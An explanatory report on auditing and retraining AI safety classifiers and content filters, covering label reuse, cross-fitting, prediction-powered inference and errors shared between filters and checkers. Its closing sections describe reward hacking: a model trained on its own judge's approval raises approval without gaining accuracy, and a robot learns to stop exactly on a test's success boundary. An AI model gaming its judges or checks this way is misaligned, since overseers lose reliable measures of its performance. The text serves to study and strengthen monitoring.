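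The passage describes a filter that engineers retrain only on messages it flagged, since its past verdicts determine what it learns next. It fits less well when an engineer tests twenty versions on one audit set, where the problem is in the evidence about the filter and the filter's inputs may be sound. The passage also doesn't specify who should approve a change or what data they should use.

The rule doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, amendments passed that year postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that could explain what counts as adequate mitigation are unfinished. Many ordinary message filters will probably not count as high-risk anyway.

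### Regime-Conditional Verification

Regime-Conditional Verification, the system of probes that Sandoval and Topcu built to correct a safety classifier's verdicts, shows how the four decisions can work in software. When the traffic drifts, the system refits the probes and leaves the classifier alone:

1. Software counts how many of the probes' estimates fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. It raises an alarm when low estimates become persistently more common than they were before the drift.
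2. After an alarm, a judge labels 300 fresh items. Some are for refitting the probes and the rest are for calibrating the probabilities they produce.
3. The new probes take an acceptance test on 300 other labelled items. They pass if recall is no more than 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and the false-alarm rate is no more than 5 points above.
4. If they fail, the judge labels another 300 items and the system tries again. After four failures, it stops, and the operator has to fine-tune the classifier itself.

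The alarm determines the first two decisions, because the loop starts a repair without anyone judging whether the drift matters. Sandoval and Topcu fixed the label budget and the tolerances before the drift experiments, so whether to accept the repair is also decided by a rule. The fitting and test items are separate, but the same language model labels both, so the test can't detect that model's mistakes.

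Sandoval and Topcu tested the loop on recorded exchanges screened by Llama-Guard-3, an off-the-shelf safety classifier. In each of 100 episodes, they mixed in harmful and harmless items from one of ten categories kept out of the probes' training, gradually raising the share of these items towards a limit of 30%. New probes passed the acceptance test in 79 episodes, in 64 of them at the first attempt. The other 21 episodes ended with a call for fine-tuning, which they carried out for only one, as a demonstration.

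### What counts as a repair

The 79 successes are less impressive when compared with what the old probes would have done. Sandoval and Topcu ran both sets of probes on the same test items. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The median change was a gain of 1.4 points, or roughly one more unsafe item caught per test. The false-alarm rate changed little, and no increase reached one point.

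In the 35 episodes without an improvement, the old probes caught at least as many unsafe items as the new ones. The new probes met the recall standard, so the old ones must have met it too. The loop therefore changed the system in those episodes even though there was no problem that the recall test could detect.

This happens because the test checks only whether the new version is good enough. That is a sensible test for an operator who has promised to keep recall above a certain level, and the system did stay within its tolerance in 79 episodes. But staying within tolerance doesn't show that the loop repaired 79 failures.

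A false alarm can also lead to a pointless change. In a separate experiment, the alarm detected all 100 simulated attacks but also went off in 14 of 90 runs with no drift. After a false alarm, the old probes are probably fine, and new ones that are slightly worse can still pass. An operator could prevent this by testing the old probes first and keeping them if they meet the standard.

### A 300-label test with a 5-point tolerance

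The acceptance test is too small for the differences it has to detect. Its estimates of recall have a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance. If we treat the earlier recall as known exactly and the errors as normally distributed, a new version's chance of passing the recall test is:

| True change in recall | Standard error 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
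| No change | 95% | 84% | 76% |
| 5 points lower | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points lower | 5% | 16% | 24% |

With a standard error of 5 points, the test would reject about one in six versions that are as good as before and accept about one in six that have lost twice the permitted amount.

The fine-tuning demonstration shows that this is a practical problem. Sandoval and Topcu chose an episode from a second experiment, in which the loop could keep requesting labels until the data ran out. The loop made thirteen attempts with up to 3,720 labels, and all failed. Recall on the test items was 72.5% at both the first and last attempts, below the required level of about 76%. That is consistent with catching 37 of 51 unsafe items, two fewer than needed.

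Sandoval and Topcu later tested the original classifier with refitted probes on 2,820 items. Its recall was 78.4%, which met the standard. The classifier passed even without probes, at 76.4%. They attribute the recorded failure to the small test and accept that the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

Reducing both kinds of mistake in the table to about 5% would take roughly 200 unsafe items. In one of the test blocks, 47 of the 300 items were unsafe, so finding 200 at that rate would take about 1,300 labels. In the running example, where one message in 500 is harmful, it would take about 100,000 labels.

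### Several attempts on one test block

The label counts show that all four attempts share one test block. An episode that fails every time uses 1,500 labels, which is four audits of 300 plus one test block of 300.

This repeated testing does little harm, although it resembles the adaptive reuse that causes trouble elsewhere. After a failed test, the loop only collects more labels and refits the probes in the same way. Nobody uses the result to design the next version, and testing stops at the first pass. The remaining risk is that a bad version gets four chances to pass, but only the 15 episodes that passed on a later attempt could have benefited from the extra chances.

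Replacing the test block after each failure could make false acceptances more likely. Suppose every version is 10 points worse than before and has a 16% chance of passing. With four independent test blocks, the chance that at least one version passes is about 50%. With one shared block and four very similar versions, it stays much closer to 16%, because the same chance variation in the block affects all four results.

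The drawback is that an unlucky block can make every version fail. The thirteen failures in the demonstration all came from one small set of unsafe items, so they are weaker evidence that the probes were beyond repair than they appear. A better design would use one larger block from the start.

The second experiment also shows how much the verdicts depend on which items the loop draws. It repeated all 100 episodes with different audit samples and no fixed label budget, and 87 passed. Of the 21 that had failed under the original budget, 11 now passed, 5 of them without needing more labels than that budget allowed. Three of the 79 that had passed now failed.

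### When the loop resets its own standards

Losses in recall can also accumulate when the loop runs repeatedly, because each accepted version's recall on the test becomes the standard for the next. Each version is allowed to fall 5 points below the last, so four repairs in a row could lower measured recall by up to 20 points without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original standard would prevent this. If new kinds of harm make that standard unrealistic, someone should decide openly to lower it.

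After a repair, the loop also resets the alarm, using the recent mixture of ordinary traffic and attacks as the normal baseline for measuring later drift. Sandoval and Topcu tested the system with five series of consecutive attacks. In the longest, attack material made up 54% of the baseline after four accepted repairs, and a fifth kind of attack then raised no alarm. In another series, an attack raised no alarm after three repairs.

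The audit ran only after an alarm, so, as Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge, nobody could confirm that the undetected attacks were harmless. The alarm relies on the same probes that the loop repairs. If the probes are confidently wrong about a new kind of harm, they neither correct the classifier nor raise the alarm. An operator therefore needs to keep auditing a random sample of traffic even when the alarm is silent, and the loop must not control the size or timing of that audit.

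## Whether withholding audit labels makes the filter worse

Withholding audit labels from engineers does harm. While the audit team holds back a message from a new scam that the filter missed, the filter keeps passing similar messages, and people lose money. Most of this harm comes from withholding labels permanently, which a fair audit doesn't require.

### The case for training on audited errors

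Some labels improve a model far more than others. Suppose every message that scores above an unknown cutoff between 0 and 1 is harmful. If an engineer always has reviewers label a message in the middle of the remaining range, each label halves that range, and ten labels locate the cutoff to within about 0.001. With randomly chosen messages, the same precision takes about 2,000 labels. *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of MIT course notes, makes this comparison in general terms, with error shrinking like $2^{-n}$ for $n$ chosen labels and $1/n$ for $n$ random ones. The notes add that retraining a large model after every label takes a lot of computation.

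*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a practical version at Google Ads. A language model sorted ads into clickbait and harmless. Software then picked out pairs of similar ads that the model had sorted differently, and experts labelled them. The larger of two models agreed with experts more after training on 250 to 450 expert labels than after training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.56 instead of 0.36 on an easier task and 0.38 instead of 0.23 on a harder one. The smaller model scored about the same with either set of labels. Some of the gain may have come from better labels, since the crowd workers often disagreed with the experts.

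These results support labelling hard cases, but a random audit contains few of them (less than one miss a day in the running example). An operator that wants training data would do better to have reviewers label messages that scored just below the threshold, which it can do without involving the audit.

The case for releasing an audit label is much stronger when the filter scored a harmful message as obviously harmless. A search near the threshold would have missed that message, and it may be the operator's only example of a new kind of harm.

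Krause and Chang did keep separate test labels by randomly splitting the experts' labels between training and evaluation. But both sets came from the confusing pairs, and about 40% of those ads were clickbait, compared with under 1% in production. The evaluation therefore measured how well the model handled hard cases, but couldn't measure how much clickbait got through.

### A detector that trained on its own verdicts

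Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested whether a filter needs new human labels at all. They built a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model answer requests it should refuse. Their data covered ten months of 2023 and contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. They trained the detector on human labels from the first month, then compared three ways of continuing:

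| After the first month | Jailbreaks caught, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on human labels for every prompt | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on the detector's own verdicts | 99.7% |

Training the detector on its own verdicts cut its miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%, and training on human labels did no better. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly. New jailbreaks resembled old ones closely enough for the detector to label most of them correctly, and retraining on those labels prepared it for the next small change.

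The evaluation stayed separate from training in two ways. Each week's detector scored the following week's prompts before retraining on them, and Piet and colleagues checked those scores against human labels that the self-trained detector never received. Checking them against the detector's own verdicts would have made its miss rate zero by definition.

The false-alarm rate is less informative. A rate of 0.1% means the filter flagged fewer than 20 harmless prompts in the whole dataset. The rate may also be 0.1% because Piet and colleagues set it there, if they chose the thresholds on the test weeks.

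Self-training did much worse in other versions of the experiment. This table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Setup | No retraining | Own verdicts | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector, one month of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Main detector, one week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| A model about a third of the size | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
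| Main model frozen, new final layer | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last three rows, the filter missed 2.5% to 5.4% of jailbreaks without human labels, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% with them. Piet and colleagues ran each of these variants only once, but the differences are large. An operator would gain less than this by releasing an audit, because the human labels covered every prompt and an audit covers a small sample.

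Retraining the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about lowered its catch rate from 99.8% to 97.8%. This is compatible with the Google result, because experts labelled the hard cases there, whereas a detector's own labels are least reliable on such cases.

Self-training also failed against new kinds of attack. The detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful prompts from two automated methods absent from its training data. Retraining on its own verdicts would have taught it that the rest were harmless. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could also make a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. The dataset contained few such attacks, since most of its jailbreaks came from 76 templates, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector. Human labels would probably matter more against attackers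 who do adapt.

### Delayed release

An operator can make a monthly routine, called delayed release, of passing used audit samples to the engineers. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 random items a month for a filter that sees one harmful item in ten. Each monthly batch then contains about 100 harmful items. (In the running example it would contain two.) The operator would follow this schedule:

1. During January, software records the verdict of the version in service on each audited item. Nobody changes the filter.
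2. At the end of the month, the audit team reports the miss rate and retires the batch from auditing.
3. Engineers receive all 1,000 labels and train February's version on them.
4. February's batch measures February's version, and the cycle repeats.

Auditors use January's labels to estimate the miss rate of the version in service that month. Engineers then train February's version on those labels, so the labels aren't used to estimate its miss rate. After a year, engineers have received all 12,000 labels. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes a similar practice called interleaved chunks, in which labels that arrive late are collected in batches and used first for testing, then for retraining.

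Audits lose little by retiring old labels when traffic drifts. *Active learning for data streams* (2023), a survey, warns that a fixed test set may suit drifting traffic poorly, so January's labels would soon have become a worse test anyway.

The delay does make the filter worse. Suppose the filter misses 30% of harmful items on 1 January, and every 1,000 labels used for training lower that rate by 5 percentage points. With delayed release, the miss rate is 30% in January, 25% in February and 20% in March. If engineers trained on each label as it arrived, the rate would fall smoothly and average 17.5% in March, 2.5 points lower than with the delay.

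In *JailbreaksOverTime*, waiting longer between rounds of training on human labels lowered the detection rate much less. At a 0.3% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks with weekly or monthly retraining and 99.6% with retraining every two months.

This schedule puts each new version into service untested. To add an acceptance test, the operator can run the candidate silently during February, score both versions on February's batch, and release the candidate in March if it passes. This adds another month of delay, so in the example the version in service in March would miss 25%, which is 7.5 points more than with immediate training. That is a serious drawback if the filter is improving by 5 points a month, but few filters keep improving at that rate.

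The audit team can tell engineers about a dangerous miss before the end of the month without affecting the current version's measured miss rate, as long as software has already recorded that version's verdict on the item. But the operator can then no longer use the item to test a candidate. The team should release all of that day's labels, because removing only the misses from a test set makes any filter look better.

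### Test-then-train

Test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation, shortens the delay to almost nothing. The current version of the filter scores an item, a reviewer labels it, the operator records whether that version was right, and the software immediately trains on the label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) traces the method to work by Dawid in 1984.

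Each version depends on every earlier result, which sounds like adaptive reuse. But each item tests only a version that has never seen its label. Let $\ell_t$ be 1 if the filter misses the $t$-th harmful item and 0 if it catches it, and let $e_t$ be the true miss rate of the version that scored it. If the items are random draws from traffic, then

$$E[\ell_t\mid\text{all earlier items and labels}]=e_t$$

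so the measured average, $\frac1T\sum_t\ell_t$, differs from the average of the true rates only by chance. The Hoeffding bound for a single fixed version also holds for this average, so further rounds of adaptation don't increase the number of labels needed.

However, the average doesn't describe any particular version. In the example, the true miss rate falls from 30% to 15% over three months, so the measured average would be about 22.5%. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) calls the method more pessimistic than periodic testing on a holdout set, because it counts a model's early mistakes. If a filter is getting worse, the average will instead understate its current miss rate.

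*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) describes two remedies: averaging only over a recent window or giving older results less weight. With a window of the latest 1,000 labels, the estimate at the end of March would be about 17.5%. A shorter window would be more current but contain fewer harmful items.

*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) scores each item using the prediction made when the item arrived, which matters when labels come late. If a fraud label takes two weeks, the latest version of the filter may already have trained on other payments from the same fraud ring. Its prediction would then look better than the one the filter actually gave. If only some items ever get labels, averaging over those items alone also brings back the selection bias that inverse-probability weighting corrects.

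The larger drawback of test-then-train is that nobody decides whether to accept each new version. The method measures versions fairly, but only once they are in service, so a bad update does its harm before it shows up in the average.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting estimates how well a new version will perform before it goes live, without holding back any labels from its training. At the end of March, the operator randomly divides the month's 1,000 labels into five folds of 200 each. It trains five versions of the filter, each on earlier data plus four of the folds, and tests each version on the fold left out of its training. The operator then trains the version for release on all 1,000 labels.

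The result estimates the average miss rate of five versions that never go into service. Each trained on 800 of March's 1,000 labels, so in the example they would miss about 16%, compared with 15% for the version trained on all of them. Zwart's method of leaving out one item at a time is the extreme case, with 1,000 folds.

At the end of March, the three methods would therefore use the same number of labels to estimate different things:

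| Method | What March's labels estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | The version in service throughout March | 20% |
| Test-then-train | The average of the versions in service during March | 17.5% |
| Cross-fitting | The average of five versions never in service | 16% |

Under all three methods, April would begin with a version that misses 15%, which none of the methods measures directly. The standard error is about 4 points in each case, so one month's results couldn't reliably distinguish these values. An operator comparing a cross-fitted figure for the new filter with a delayed-release figure for the old one should still know that the figures describe different versions.

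Cross-fitting works only if software can repeat the entire process for each fold, including the choice of threshold, so it can't test a rule that an engineer wrote after reading all 1,000 messages. Copies of one scam can also end up in several folds, which makes the filter look better at recognizing new scams than it is, unless the operator keeps all copies in the same fold. And if engineers cross-fit twenty designs and keep the best, its score will be too high because choosing the top score favors designs that got lucky.

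### Tax audits that serve two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses audits both to find evasion and to estimate how much of it there is. Its operational audits concentrate on returns that seem likely to owe more tax. Its National Research Program audits a random sample, stratified by characteristics such as income, to help estimate the tax gap between what people owe and what they pay on time. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, report that the IRS also uses the random audits to train a risk model for selecting returns. It did not use operational audits to train that model or to estimate misreported individual income.

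Using random audits for both purposes is harmless here because training a model on last year's audits doesn't change last year's tax gap. Similarly, an operator can train a filter on random labels and still use them to estimate what share of last month's messages were harmful, but not how many of the harmful ones the newly trained filter would miss.

But random audits are expensive, and many fall on people who have done nothing wrong. According to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the IRS's research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of these came from a random sample covering all returns. The IRS chose the other 2,500 because its models predicted a large change in tax. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax gap estimate less certain.

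Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims. They treated results from random audits for 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each method to select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice. The table shows the extra tax found, how far the estimate of mean underpaid tax was from the true value on average (bias), and how much that estimate varied between runs (spread).

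| How the method chose audits | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% random, the rest highest predicted | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted amount, favours the groups with higher predictions, and chooses at random within each group. Because every return has a known chance of selection, weighting gives an unbiased estimate. The method found three times as much tax as random auditing, but its estimates varied 1.7 times as much.

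The method with 10% random audits used a model to estimate underpaid tax for the whole population. Its typical error, combining bias and spread, was about 10%, compared with 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling, so the biased estimate was usually closer to the truth. But Henderson and colleagues could measure the bias only because they knew the result for every return. They consider estimates without a guarantee unacceptable for many public purposes, and a tax authority wouldn't know whether its model was off by 6% or 60%. If the operator used only the random 10% for its estimate, the spread would rise to 37.4%.

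Random selection also doesn't help examiners find hidden income. GAO reports that adjusting for what examiners missed raises the IRS's estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

Cutting audits can hurt measurement and training. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that staff cuts may leave too few audit results to train new models or retrain old ones. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, recommended that the IRS use past audit results to monitor and improve its selection models. The IRS can do both if it tests the current model on each year's results before training on them.

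### Prediction-powered inference

An operator can also reduce the number of human labels that measurement requires. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small set of trusted labels with a model's predictions on a much larger set. The human labels show how far the model's answers are off on average, and the method subtracts that error:

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)}_{\text{model's answer on many items}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)}_{\text{its average error on a few}}$$

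Here $f$ is the model's label for an item, $Y_i$ is the human label, and $\hat\theta$ estimates the average that humans would give if they labelled everything. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-Y)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}}$$

With a large $N$, the precision depends mainly on how consistently the model agrees with people.

Suppose a version of the monthly filter misses 20% of harmful items, and these misses make up 2% of all traffic. Reviewers check 1,000 random items for misses, and a language model checks another 100,000. The model recognizes 80% of misses and wrongly reports one on 0.5% of other items. Estimating the misses' share of traffic from the human labels alone gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and adding the model's labels reduces it to 0.30. With the model's labels, the operator could instead keep the standard error at 0.44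 using about 460 human labels and send the other 540 straight to the engineers.

A worse model can make the estimate less precise. If the model wrongly labels 2% of other items as misses, the standard error rises to 0.49 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a remedy that multiplies the model's predictions by a weight. Any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. A weight of about 0.45 would lower the standard error here to 0.36 points.

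The method helps much less when harm is rare. In the running example, misses make up 0.04% of messages, so even the better model would report more than ten false misses for every real one. With the best weight, the model's 100,000 labels would improve the estimate about as much as adding 5% more human labels would.

The few human labels have to meet three conditions:

- They must come from the same traffic as the items that only the model labels. Reviewers can't check last month's complaints and use them to correct the model's labels on this month's messages.
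- The model must not have trained on them. To estimate the filter's miss rate, the filter must not have trained on them either.
- They must be correct, because the method treats any difference between the model and a reviewer as the model's mistake.

Suppose engineers break the second condition by training the less accurate model on the 1,000 human labels until it reproduces all of them, while its performance on other items stays the same. The correction becomes zero, and the estimated share of misses in traffic is 3.6%, give or take 0.1 points, when the true share is 2%. Prediction-powered inference therefore lets an operator hold back fewer labels, but the operator still has to hold back some. Cross-fitting can also help, if each human label is used to correct a version of the model trained on the other folds.

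An operator that repeats the estimate every week also has to allow for repeated testing. Glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a software library, simulates 50 weeks in which a model judges 100 conversations a week and people check 20 of them. The true error rate stays at 28%, below an alarm threshold of 30%. Computing a separate confidence interval each week set off four false alarms, while a method designed for repeated checks set off none.

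In a second simulation, the error rate passed 30% in week 18 and kept climbing. The safer method didn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%, even though its settings allowed up to a 30% chance of a false alarm. It was slow partly because it tracks the average error rate since the first week, and the early weeks with few errors kept that average low after the rate began to rise.

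## Independent checkers and the errors they share with the filter

Delayed release, cross-fitting and the other ways of reusing labels all treat the audit label as correct. An operator who wants someone other than the filter's engineers to decide on recalibration must therefore choose who supplies those labels. One option is an independent checker, which can be a second model, a separate team or an outside body. The checker labels the audited messages and reports whether the filter needs recalibration, but doesn't choose or build the fix.

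An audit misses any errors that the checker shares with the filter, even if the operator draws many fresh messages each time. If neither recognizes a scam that looks like a polite invoice, the audit counts the scam as harmless.

### When the checker misses the same messages

Suppose the filter in the running example misses 20% of harmful messages and the checker fails to recognize 10% of them. The damage depends on how far these mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for harmful messages that a filter and a checker both miss:

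$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared mistakes. In the example, the terms are 2% and $12\%\times\rho$.

The audit can count only the harmful messages that the checker recognizes, so the measured miss rate is

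$$\frac{p_1-P(\text{both miss})}{1-p_2}=p_1-\frac{\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)p_2(1-p_2)}}{1-p_2}$$

| Correlation | Missed by both, out of 2,000 | Filter's misses, as the checker counts them | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 360 of 1,800 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 300 of 1,800 | 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 240 of 1,800 | 13.3% |
| 0.67 | 200 | 200 of 1,800 | 11.1% |

The checker has the same 10% miss rate in every row. If its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, it misses 10% of the harmful messages the filter caught and 10% of those the filter missed, so the measured rate is correct. Shared mistakes make the filter look better than it is, and a larger audit only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. The calculation assumes that the checker applies the same standard to flagged and passed messages and never calls a harmless message harmful.

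### Coupled audits

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines the effects of shared mistakes over many rounds of tuning. It considers AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that a "development judge" scores well. An audit then measures whether those changes helped. For a message filter, the development judge could be a language model that labels the tuning sample.

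Let $u(c)$ be the true quality of version $c$. The development score $r$ and the audit score $\hat a$ are

$$r(c)=u(c)+b(c)+\varepsilon(c)\qquad \hat a(c)=u(c)+\lambda\,b(c)+\xi(c)$$

The judge has a systematic bias $b$, while $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ are separate errors. The number $\lambda$ is the share of the judge's bias that carries over to the audit. It is 0 if the checker's errors are unrelated to the bias and 1 if the checker is the same judge used in the same way.

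Their Proposition 2 assumes that the audit's separate error averages zero for every version the loop could select. Subtracting the first version's audit score from the final version's then gives

$$E[\text{audited gain}]-E[\text{true gain}]=\lambda\,E\big[b(S_{\text{final}})-b(s_0)\big]$$

where $s_0$ is the first version and $S_{\text{final}}$ the last. The proposition also gives a lower bound on the damage. If $\lambda$ is not negative, every accepted change raises the bias by at least $\delta$, and no change lowers it, then the audit overstates the gain by at least $\lambda\delta$ times the expected number of accepted changes.

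Suppose the language model that labels the tuning sample thinks fake invoices are harmless. Tuning then teaches the filter to let them through, and the model doesn't count them as misses. Over five changes, true recall rises by 1 percentage point, while the judge's overstatement of recall grows by 2 points per change, or 10 in total. The judge reports a gain of 11 points. The audit reports:

| $\lambda$ | True gain | Inherited bias | Audited gain |
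|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 0 | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 5 points | 6 points |
| 1 | 1 point | 10 points | 11 points |

At $\lambda=1$, the audit appears to confirm the judge's result on new messages. The middle row may be more deceptive, because an operator who sees the gain shrink from 11 points to 6 could attribute the drop to an ordinary optimism gap and trust the remaining 6. If true recall had instead fallen by 3 points, the audit in that row would still have reported a gain of 2.

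A checker's bias cancels out of a before-and-after comparison if it stays constant. For example, a checker that has always overlooked fake invoices can still measure an improvement correctly, provided the filter's handling of fake invoices hasn't changed. But tuning the filter tends to increase the bias, because changes that exploit it score well.

Coupling is a serious problem for delayed release. Once engineers train the filter on a checker's old labels, that checker becomes the development judge. If it also labels the next audit, $\lambda$ is 1, even though every message in the audit is new. At least some audit labels should therefore come from a source the engineers never train on.

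### Why lambda needs an outside reference

An operator can't find $\lambda$ by comparing the judge's scores with the checker's. If both call the same 100 invoices harmless, the labels are identical whether both are right or both are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any panel of judges. If the true quality of some answers were higher and every judge's error on them lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Disagreement between judges therefore reveals only the errors they don't share.

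*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that language models' ratings of another model's behaviour matched that model's description of itself in a way that human ratings of the same samples did not. Without the human ratings, the match would have looked like evidence that the self-descriptions were accurate.

Chen and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ can be estimated only against a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. They suggest an executable check, a panel of experts with a known level of agreement, or a fixed set of labelled items. The operator would score several versions of the filter against the reference, then subtract the reference score from the judge's score and from the checker's score to get each one's error. The operator would then see how much the checker's error rises when the judge's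 does.

An imprecise reference can make errors look shared when they aren't, because the operator subtracts the reference's mistakes from both scores. If the reference's random errors vary as much as the judge's bias, and other noise is negligible, a checker with a true $\lambda$ of 0 appears to have a $\lambda$ of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. They propose using two references with unrelated errors, one for each subtraction. They recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge, rather than two similar language models.

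Logic can sometimes reveal errors that two models share, even without reference answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests of models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could certify at least 11% as false without labels. It can't detect an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A message filter that consistently treats fake invoices as harmless makes this kind of mistake.

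An estimate of $\lambda$ also goes out of date. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates depend on what it reads and can't in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. A retrained filter lets through a different mixture of messages, so the operator needs to test the checker again on that mixture.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

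Language models are the cheapest checkers, but they share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

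Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal states of 15 models. With one method, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If the filter and checker in the running example had these correlations, switching to a checker from another family would raise the measured miss rate from 15.2% to 16.5%, still below the true rate of 20%.

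Gorbett and colleagues found that switching model families had almost no effect on how often two models accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. They conclude that a second model's accuracy matters more than its family. That is good advice for an operator who wants a second model to catch what the filter missed. For estimating a miss rate, correlated errors matter more, because in the earlier table an inaccurate checker did no harm unless its errors were correlated with the filter's.

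A panel of models shares errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors, the number of independent votes they were worth was

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, expanded the panel to 32 models and still got about two effective votes. They also tested a different panel on 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity, a task closer to a message filter's. By another measure, that panel's errors were about as varied as those of 2.8 independent human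 labels.

These figures may overstate how often the models are wrong. Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and people often disagree on such questions. Human annotators also shared errors, though fewer, with 5.8 effective votes on the same dataset.

Li and colleagues found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel. Replacing at most two members of a panel of five or seven made its errors 25% to 56% more varied and slightly improved its accuracy. The models they removed were among the most accurate but duplicated one another's mistakes. Finding such replacements requires human labels, so the operator still needs an outside reference.

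### Judges that approved more while accuracy stood still

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how training can exploit a judge's mistakes. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted, and used a hidden answer key only for auditing. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

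Judges from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, although they had played no part in it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

Zhou had suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could write out its reasoning, it got 84% of problems right before training, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points afterward. Even so, the experiment shows why an unchanged checker may not stay reliable. Detectors kept out of training can still lose accuracy when engineers train a model against another detector.

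Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project in which a software test accepted a new skill only after replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. Yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The test counted any position inside a spherical boundary as a successful reach, and the system learned to stop exactly on the boundary.

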